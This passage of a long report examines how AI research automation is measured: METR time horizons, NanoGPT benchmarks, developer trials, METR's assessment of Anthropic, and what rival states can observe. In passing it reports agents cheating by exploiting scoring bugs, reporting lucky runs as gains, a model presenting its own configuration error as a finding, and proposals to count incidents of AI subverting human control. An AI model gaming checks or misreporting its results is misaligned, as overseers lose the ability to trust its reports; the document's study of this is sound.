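Here the old model's monthly gain falls from 10% to 7% because the easy improvements are gone. The new model more than makes up for this, raising the pace to 11% a month, so research is speeding itself up. If the new model had managed only 9% from the current methods, research would be slowing down, even though the new model would still be a better researcher than the old one.

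The laboratory would have to repeat the test with different numbers of chips, to see how far labour can replace compute, and check the methods that performed best in a large training run. It would also have to repeat all of this with each new generation, since β, λ and ρ could change.

Only frontier laboratories have both the newest models and enough chips to do this properly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest figures that laboratories could publish in the meantime, including how fast their training efficiency is improving, what share of their technical advances comes from AI, and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running agents. They found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running agents for research. This spending is probably growing fast, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents had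 grown 100-fold in six months. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

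## How outsiders test the ability to do AI research

Outsiders can give research tasks to any model they can download or pay to use, and compare its work with people's. Rival governments can do this too. Such tests get harder to build as models improve, and a model can score well on them without being able to replace the people who do the job. Outsiders also can't find out whether AI research is speeding itself up, because they lack the necessary chips and unreleased models.

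### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a person with the relevant expertise takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR starts by timing people. Its tasks come from three collections, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes: small computer jobs, more demanding software engineering, and research engineering for machine learning. The model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results, on the assumption that the chance of success falls steadily as tasks get longer. Such a curve has the form:

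chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly the success rate falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model succeeds at 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours, though it will usually finish a four-hour task much sooner than a person would. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* points out that many real jobs need more than 50% reliability. For 80% reliability, the same curve gives a horizon of only about 42 minutes.

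METR first estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which METR's David Rein discusses in the podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026).

On 20 November 2026 METR published a large update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months, which would multiply the time horizon by eight in a year.

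The models did much worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This method works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is hard to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

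### Why long time horizons are so uncertain

METR can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if the model fails at a good share of the longer tasks. The tasks used in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, the newsletter Understanding AI reported.

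An invented example shows how a few tasks can have such a large effect. Suppose a test's 20 longest tasks each take people eight hours, and success falls with task length as in the example above. A model that solves 15 of them has an estimated horizon of 32 hours. Solving three fewer would more than halve the estimate, to 13 hours, and solving three more would quadruple it, to 128 hours.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 week-long tasks would take 4,000 hours of expert work, or $600,000 at $150 an hour. In June 2026 METR tried to find the limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities quickly by giving the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some in research, but it found no limit. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably still unable to automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but the task results alone could not establish that.

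The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and uses estimates where nobody did. A November reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Such an error would also shift competing models' horizons in the same direction. METR's data are therefore better for ranking two models, or judging how fast the frontier is moving, than for deciding whether a model can do a day's work or a week's.

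Even an accurate ratio between two models' time horizons is hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI, tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a Chinese model had one-tenth of an American model's horizon, the gap in ability could be small or large, depending on how long the two horizons were.

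A company could also raise its score by training on tasks like those in the test, perhaps without meaning to. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks, all with public topics, covered the range from one to four hours, which separated the best models for much of 2025.

### Benchmarks made from AI research

METR's RE-Bench, released in November 2024, tests research engineering more directly. People and agents get the same machine-learning problems and try to improve a measurable result, such as the speed of a program. METR compared 71 attempts by human experts with attempts by agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. The agents did better than people when both had little time but fell behind when both had more.

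RE-Bench probably does little to distinguish the newest models from one another. Its problems are part of the task collection used to measure the time horizon, and that collection ran short of hard tasks in early 2026. Testers have increasingly turned to the NanoGPT speed-training contest. It has no maximum score, and people keep setting new records for agents to beat.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* is one way to turn the contest into a test. It gives an agent the program behind one of 19 earlier records and asks it to reproduce the next improvement, with or without hints. This tests whether an agent can rebuild a known discovery, which is useful to a country trying to catch up, but a leading country also needs agents that make new discoveries.

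Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tests something closer to discovery. The company, which sells computing power and tools for training AI, asked 18 models to improve the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the model after each batch of data. Each model's score was the share of the gap to a target that it closed. Claude Fable 5 closed 82%, Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 closed 52% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. Unlike many older benchmarks, this one still separates the models clearly.

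But the scores depend on the agent software and the length of the test as well as the model. Kimi K3 closed 52% of the gap when it ran in Prime Intellect's agent software and 46% in Moonshot's. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 after 24 hours, but Kimi K3 finished well ahead. A government that compared the two models for only a day would have ranked them wrongly for longer projects.

### How much research an agent's budget buys

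A time horizon doesn't account for an agent's costs, and an agent that needs $50,000 of chips to do $1,000 of human work is little use to a laboratory. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure in dollars called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on a problem. The agent would make more progress on a smaller budget, and the person on a larger one.

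METR tested this on NanoGPT. It estimated that each 1% of extra speed takes $2,500 of human labour, based mainly on interviews with two prolific contributors, which implied about 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. METR then set agents to work on the record program from March 2026, which trained the model in 85.56 seconds. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. METR estimates that $3,000 of human labour would increase speed by 1.2%, so even the best agent had saved only about one second by the point where a person would have caught up with it.

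The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from picking out lucky runs, and they disappeared when METR ran the models' final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR had given the agents constant access to many chips, which they used wastefully.

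The estimate of human costs is rough, but METR expects the ranking of agents to hold even if the estimate is wrong, because the error would affect all of them. A bigger limitation is that METR tested agents working alone. A researcher who used an agent for the cheap improvements and then took over might do better than either would alone. NanoGPT is also far smaller than a frontier model, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on the contest.

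The expenditure horizon would stop working as a measure if agents made more progress than people at every budget, because the two progress curves would never cross. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research.

The July results are already out of date. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and called it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a budget version of the NanoGPT contest. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic supplied some of the information and had a chance to edit METR's summary, which METR then approved, so this was not purely an outside test.

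### Why a high score is not automation

Most of these tests score answers automatically, which can miss faults that matter at work. In August 2025 METR reported that code that passed automatic checks often wasn't ready for use because it was badly tested, formatted or written. Agents also cheat, for example by exploiting bugs in the scoring program.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with company data. It finds that, at 80% reliability, the time horizons inferred from METR's work are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI sees internally. The ratio is rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from scores on a different index, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by measurement error alone.

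A randomised trial can measure AI's effect on real work instead. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, so the result was only just distinguishable from no effect.

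The slowdown has ended, but the developers' mistake about it still matters because surveys remain a common source of evidence. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically thought AI had made their work worth 1.4 to 2 times as much. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer AI, and in February 2026 it reported that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR thought AI had probably made developers faster, but it could no longer measure by how much. Developers had become so reliant on AI that they refused to work without it, according to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026).

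Such refusals can hide a large effect. Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their work and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer won't risk doing the first half without AI and keeps it out of the trial, the trial will find no saving. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it for comparison.

### Testing models on a whole job

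Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results as they would a colleague's work. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

That doesn't mean AI could do 65% of Epoch's work, because a colleague who handed in any of these results would have had to revise it, and the missing third was often the hard part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone has to notice a mistake like that before a laboratory uses computing power to follow it up.

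Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In November, Epoch tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general index. Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

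Epoch's trial is small, and its staff both set the tasks and judged the answers. Epoch's work is mostly research about AI, so the trial provides less evidence about the engineering of large training runs. The models failed every task partly because of which tasks Epoch kept. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that work. A test that removes each task once AI can do it will always show AI failing, so the list of removed tasks is worth publishing alongside the scores.

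Epoch AI has proposed a list of more than sixty AI research tasks that would make such gaps easier to see. Epoch rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement. If a benchmark score rose, analysts could use the list to see which tasks AI had improved at and which it had not, such as coordinating five projects that have no clear measure of success.

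The number of tasks automated would still be a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If AI did 54 of 60 tasks instantly, 90% of the list would be automated. But if the other six had taken up 40% of researchers' time, research could go at most 2.5 times as fast. Epoch also warns that AI might do research in ways that don't resemble human work. For example, agents that can share their full records may never need to write a memo, so automating memo-writing might not matter.

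### Governments as testers

The US and British governments also test models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that DeepSeek's lagged most in software engineering and cybersecurity. The department also administers the export controls on chips, so it has a stake in how far behind China appears to be. The UK AI Security Institute has concentrated on dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and on whether safeguards work. It can often test models before their release.

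The American comparison is relevant because software engineering is a large part of AI research, but it did not measure whether either country's models could run a research programme. Private testers have come closer to comparing the two countries. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous abilities as the best models of late 2024, and Prime Intellect gave American and Chinese models the same research task. But neither tester ranked countries by their ability to automate research.

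A ranking of countries by their ability to do AI research with AI would have to account for how many agents each country could run. Suppose two countries had equally good models, and a useful result took $10,000 of computing with either. If one country could spend $1 billion and the other $100 million, the first would get 100,000 results and the second 10,000, despite equal test scores, at least until the agents ran out of problems they could solve.

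A ranking would also have to include the models that laboratories use privately. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, and METR sometimes skips a release or takes a while to test it. If a laboratory used a new model for three months before releasing it and METR published a result a month later, rivals would see that result four months after the laboratory began using the model.

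## What laboratories' own records show, and what rival states can learn

Laboratories have information about their research that outside testers can't measure, such as how their unreleased models perform and how many chips each project uses. A government that wants to know how far a laboratory has automated its research depends mostly on what the laboratory discloses. METR's examination of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the closest by an outsider so far, but its findings are consistent with widely different degrees of automation.

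### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its assessment on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR measurements from several parts of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

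Anthropic could refuse requests for data and redact confidential information, but METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had much at stake in the result. METR doesn't seem to have been looking for a dramatic finding. Its team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

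Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by the day most employees could start using it, which puts released and unreleased models on one timeline. It then compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Estimate | Pace after October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
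|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the spread of task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | about 2 |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The assumptions about difficulty matter at least as much, because a capability index has no natural unit. If one model solves half of a set of problems and its successor solves three-quarters, the number of points the successor gains depends on how much harder the newly solved problems are. METR thought most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well. The published scores alone therefore can't rule out that Anthropic's pace has barely changed.

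METR's team also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted. The team was not unanimous, and METR said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade.

Someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could have reached a different conclusion, because Mowshowitz notes that their scores fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no other change of pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

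### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the rise in Anthropic's pace. It thinks several factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

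If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half the progress, and training compute is growing no faster, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the laboratory has no extra chips for experiments, labour has to rise ninefold to triple the pace. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find and guesses that researchers need to be about ten times as productive.

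That is close to what staff reported in informal Slack polls, where they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People can also mean different things by "faster". Redwood Research suggests a strict definition, under which AI speeds a company up fourfold if the company would be just as happy to give up the AI and instead have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Staff answering a quick poll may have been thinking only of their coding.

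Cotra's calculation leaves out any extra growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this extra growth was probably large. Once AI gives researchers more ideas to test, each chip available for testing becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would give them more chips. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion to the gain in labour. He then uses the earlier labour-compute formula, with exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, to divide METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a laboratory can give more chips to experiments without making its main training runs grow faster.

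Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do and has no record of what it did. Chips for research may also have become more expensive as Anthropic needed more of them, since it had to buy them or take them from training and customers. He calculates that AI's share would return to 80% if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the increase that made economic sense. He finds so small an increase hard to believe after a full year.

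METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic moved chips to research only because AI had given researchers more to test, then neither the extra work nor the move would have happened without AI. But another country might get equally good AI and have no spare chips to move to research. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling a laboratory's labour alone speeds it up by 46%, while doubling both labour and research compute doubles its pace.

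Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its monthly research compute from before October 2025 onwards. Steady growth in research compute was already part of the old pace, so Tadepalli's explanation fails unless that compute began to grow faster at about the time the scores did.

Experiments could also help. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (adapts it with further training). METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone used some AI, METR didn't have to find people willing to work without it. The pilot covered only one task, with an easily measured result, but METR could repeat it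 with different compute budgets to see how much of the gain depends on chips.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments by the blogger nostalgebraist, responds to METR's assessment with an explanation that doesn't involve research agents. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's scores didn't begin rising about twice as fast until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same one-time benefit from a new kind of training, a year or so after OpenAI.

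The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. More generations of models would help test it. A one-time change in training should leave Anthropic at a steady new pace, while a growing contribution from AI should keep raising the pace, unless harder problems cancel the gains.

### Why eight times as much code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

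Some of the extra code also does work that people would never have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so the estimate overstates the time saved.

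Writing code is only part of research, so eight times as much code makes a researcher less than eight times as productive, even if every line is as useful as before. If code counts for 40% of a researcher's output, and that share is used as an exponent like those in the labour-compute formula, the researcher becomes 2.3 times as productive (8^0.4). With the same number of chips, software progress would then be about 1.6 times as fast. If each line is only half as useful as before, it would be 1.4 times as fast.

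Thomas Kwa of METR made a more careful calculation in July. He found that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

Anthropic has also tested Claude on tasks closer to research. With each new model, it asks Claude to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But skilled engineers have already spent years improving a laboratory's main training programs, so a 52-fold speedup is unlikely there.

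Anthropic also tested judgement. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared their suggestions with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose only moments when a person had gone wrong, these scores don't mean that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, and the improvement over five months is more informative than either score.

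### How much research agents finish alone

In September OpenAI reported that its agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. That figure includes time spent on dead ends, so OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

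OpenAI's November follow-up estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, agents would finish both without help about 20% of the time.

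These rates depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. As agents improve, people may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. People may also learn what agents are bad at and stop giving them those tasks, which would exaggerate it. For the September figures, an AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

Google DeepMind has said that its models have not reached the thresholds for automated research in its safety framework. Outsiders learn much less from this than they would from a figure, because the statement would be true whether a model was just below a threshold or far below it.

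Laboratories would be easier to compare if they all measured the same things. Alan Chan and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), propose a set of metrics that includes capital's share of research spending, roughly the fraction spent on compute rather than people. Suppose a laboratory spends $600 million a year on research compute and $300 million on research staff. If compute spending rises to $2.7 billion while staff spending stays the same, capital's share goes from 67% to 90%. The laboratory may be running agents instead of hiring people, but it may just be running bigger experiments. To tell which, an analyst would need separate figures for compute spending on agents and on experiments.

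Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how researchers spend their time. If agents take over the coding, researchers will spend more time on whatever agents can't yet do. Those who spend much of the day waiting for experiments probably need more chips, while those who spend it deciding which results to trust are short of good judgement, which more chips would not provide. This record would bear directly on the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. Chan and colleagues also want laboratories to count incidents in which AI systems subvert human control.

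Anthropic has proposed three measurements of its own: how much research AI leads, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Its first figures include an estimate that Claude leads 26% of research. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations roughly the same access as its own risk assessors.

### A warning threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

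Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

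In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

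Reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. No one can yet measure precisely enough to apply this threshold, so Anthropic has to use its judgement to decide whether it has crossed the threshold it set. A foreign government reading the public report in August would have learned that the figure was below 2, but not how close to 2 Anthropic thought it was.

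### What informs a government may help a rival

Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competing laboratories how to go faster. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

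Anthropic's reason is plausible. The best evidence that AI is speeding up research would probably include which parts of training had improved most, which experiments agents had made possible and how many chips the laboratory gave to agents. A rival could copy each of those choices. The figure of "about twice as fast" is less useful to a rival, though it still suggests research agents are worth paying for. But a company could give the same reason to hide something embarrassing, and the public can't check whether it did. METR could at least disclose when a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

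The US government could see the evidence without publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. More people would then know the company's secrets, which would make a leak more likely, but Congress would no longer have to rely on a summary.

Washington would find it much harder to use the same evidence to reassure Beijing. If the United States said that its laboratories had sped up only 1.3-fold, China would have to trust an American company, or an American non-profit that depends on the company for access. Evidence detailed enough to convince Chinese engineers would probably also teach them something. Methods that let inspectors confirm a claim without seeing the secrets behind it would help, but they are not ready.

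Secrecy also makes it easier for a rival to overestimate the lead. At 1.1 times the old pace, a laboratory makes about 13 months' worth of progress in a year, and at 2.9 times it makes about 35 months' worth. A cautious rival might plan for 35, which would give it more reason to cut corners in its own research, or even to sabotage the leader's, although the true gap might be growing slowly. A rival that planned for 13 could be just as wrong and be unprepared.

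### What intelligence services could observe

Foreign intelligence services can learn most about hardware. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, based on the total data-centre power capacity the company had disclosed. An agency could make a similar estimate for a company that disclosed nothing by using satellite images and grid connections to estimate a site's power supply. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment drew 1.4 kilowatts, for example, a one-gigawatt site could run about 700,000 chips. Companies that rent space in several clouds are harder to assess, because an image of a data centre doesn't show who is using its chips. Epoch AI was less certain about Anthropic's computing power than about OpenAI's.

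Power use reveals even less about what a laboratory is researching. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the computing it used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers used the chips for other models instead, so total computing for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Anyone monitoring OpenAI's power use would probably have missed one of the biggest changes in its research that summer. A laboratory could also move chips from customers to research agents with just as little visible change in power use.

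Rival states can learn less from a laboratory's hiring than they used to. Job advertisements and professional profiles reveal which teams are growing and what skills they want, and a sudden interest in engineers who build research agents would be informative. But as agents take over more of the work, a laboratory can expand its research without hiring. Counting only people at OpenAI in August would have missed about three-quarters of the combined running time of people and agents, though not necessarily three-quarters of the useful work.

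Released models are the easiest evidence to get, but they lag behind the models that laboratories use privately. Anthropic's released models alone did not clearly reveal a lasting acceleration, so a foreign agency that tracked only those could have missed it.

A rival state could not tell from a released model how its makers had improved it. Epoch AI suggests that most software progress may come from better data rather than new algorithms, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. An agency that tested only small models could underestimate how much those changes help. If better data matter most, a spy might have to steal large datasets, or the programs that produce them, rather than memorise a few ideas.

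Spies and hackers could get closer to the records that METR saw. They might find out which unreleased models existed, when staff began using them and how many chips went to research, all of which are hard to observe from outside. They would have much more trouble learning how much AI had sped up the research. Anthropic's employees disagreed about that, and METR, with eleven weeks of access and researchers available to explain the figures, still thought the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

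## What open research tools let a follower do

A rival government can download software that does some of the same work as a leading laboratory, even though it can't see most of what happens inside one. Researchers in the United States and China have published complete research agents that anyone can copy and run. If that software were enough to automate AI research, a leader could gain little by keeping its own tools secret.

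### Programs that design neural networks

Programs were designing neural networks well before language models could write useful code. Researchers used to design a network's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them, by hand. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used another network, called the controller, to do this. For each layer, the controller chose details such as the number and size of the filters that detect patterns in an image. A program built the network, trained it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and tested it on photographs not used in training. The controller then became more likely to produce designs like those that had scored well.

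Zoph and Le's search at Google trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 chips. White, Safari and colleagues (2023) report in *Neural Architecture Search* that it took two weeks, which comes to about 270,000 chip-hours. The winning network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, slightly less than the previous best network of similar design but more than the 3.46% misclassified by the best human-designed network in Zoph and Le's comparison.

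Architecture search soon needed far less computation. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) describes a search for small building blocks that researchers could stack into networks of different sizes. Pham, Guan and colleagues then eliminated most of the remaining computation in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018). Earlier searches trained every candidate from scratch and discarded its weights after scoring it. Pham and colleagues treated each candidate as a path through one large network, so candidates with a part in common shared that part's weights. They could then score a new design almost immediately, and they trained only the winner from scratch.

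| Search | Chips | Time | Chip-hours | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | 800 | 2 weeks | about 270,000 | 3.65% |
| *Learning Transferable Architectures*, 2017 | 450 | 3–4 days | 32,400–43,200 | 2.65% |
| Pham and colleagues, 2018 | 1 | under 16 hours | under 16 | 2.89% |

Architecture search fits the diffusion view, which expects a lead in methods to end through published research and shared tools. In fifteen months, the hardware needed for a search fell from 800 chips to one gaming card, and the results improved. Google published both methods, and Zoph and Le helped write both papers. Programmers built open-source libraries for architecture search, and White and colleagues count more than 1,000 papers on the subject since 2020.

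But people designed the most important architecture of those years, the Transformer, which another team at Google published in June 2017 and which underlies today's language models. When Pham and colleagues searched for a language model eight months later, their program could choose among about 10^15 designs, all of them recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time. That search could not have found a Transformer, however many chips it had. White and colleagues report that architecture search has beaten the best human designs on many tasks, but it chose only among the options that people had included.

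The spread of architecture search shows that a research tool can become cheap very quickly, but not that a follower with cheap tools can do without the leader's best ideas, because Google published the Transformer and followers could use it too.

### A night with autoresearch

Today's research agents replace the controller with a language model. The model can rewrite any part of the training program, so people no longer have to list the possible designs in advance. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a very small example called autoresearch.

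The tool has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it, so the agent cannot raise its score by altering the test. The second contains a small language model and the program that trains it, and the agent may change anything there. The third is a page of plain English instructions that a person writes and revises.

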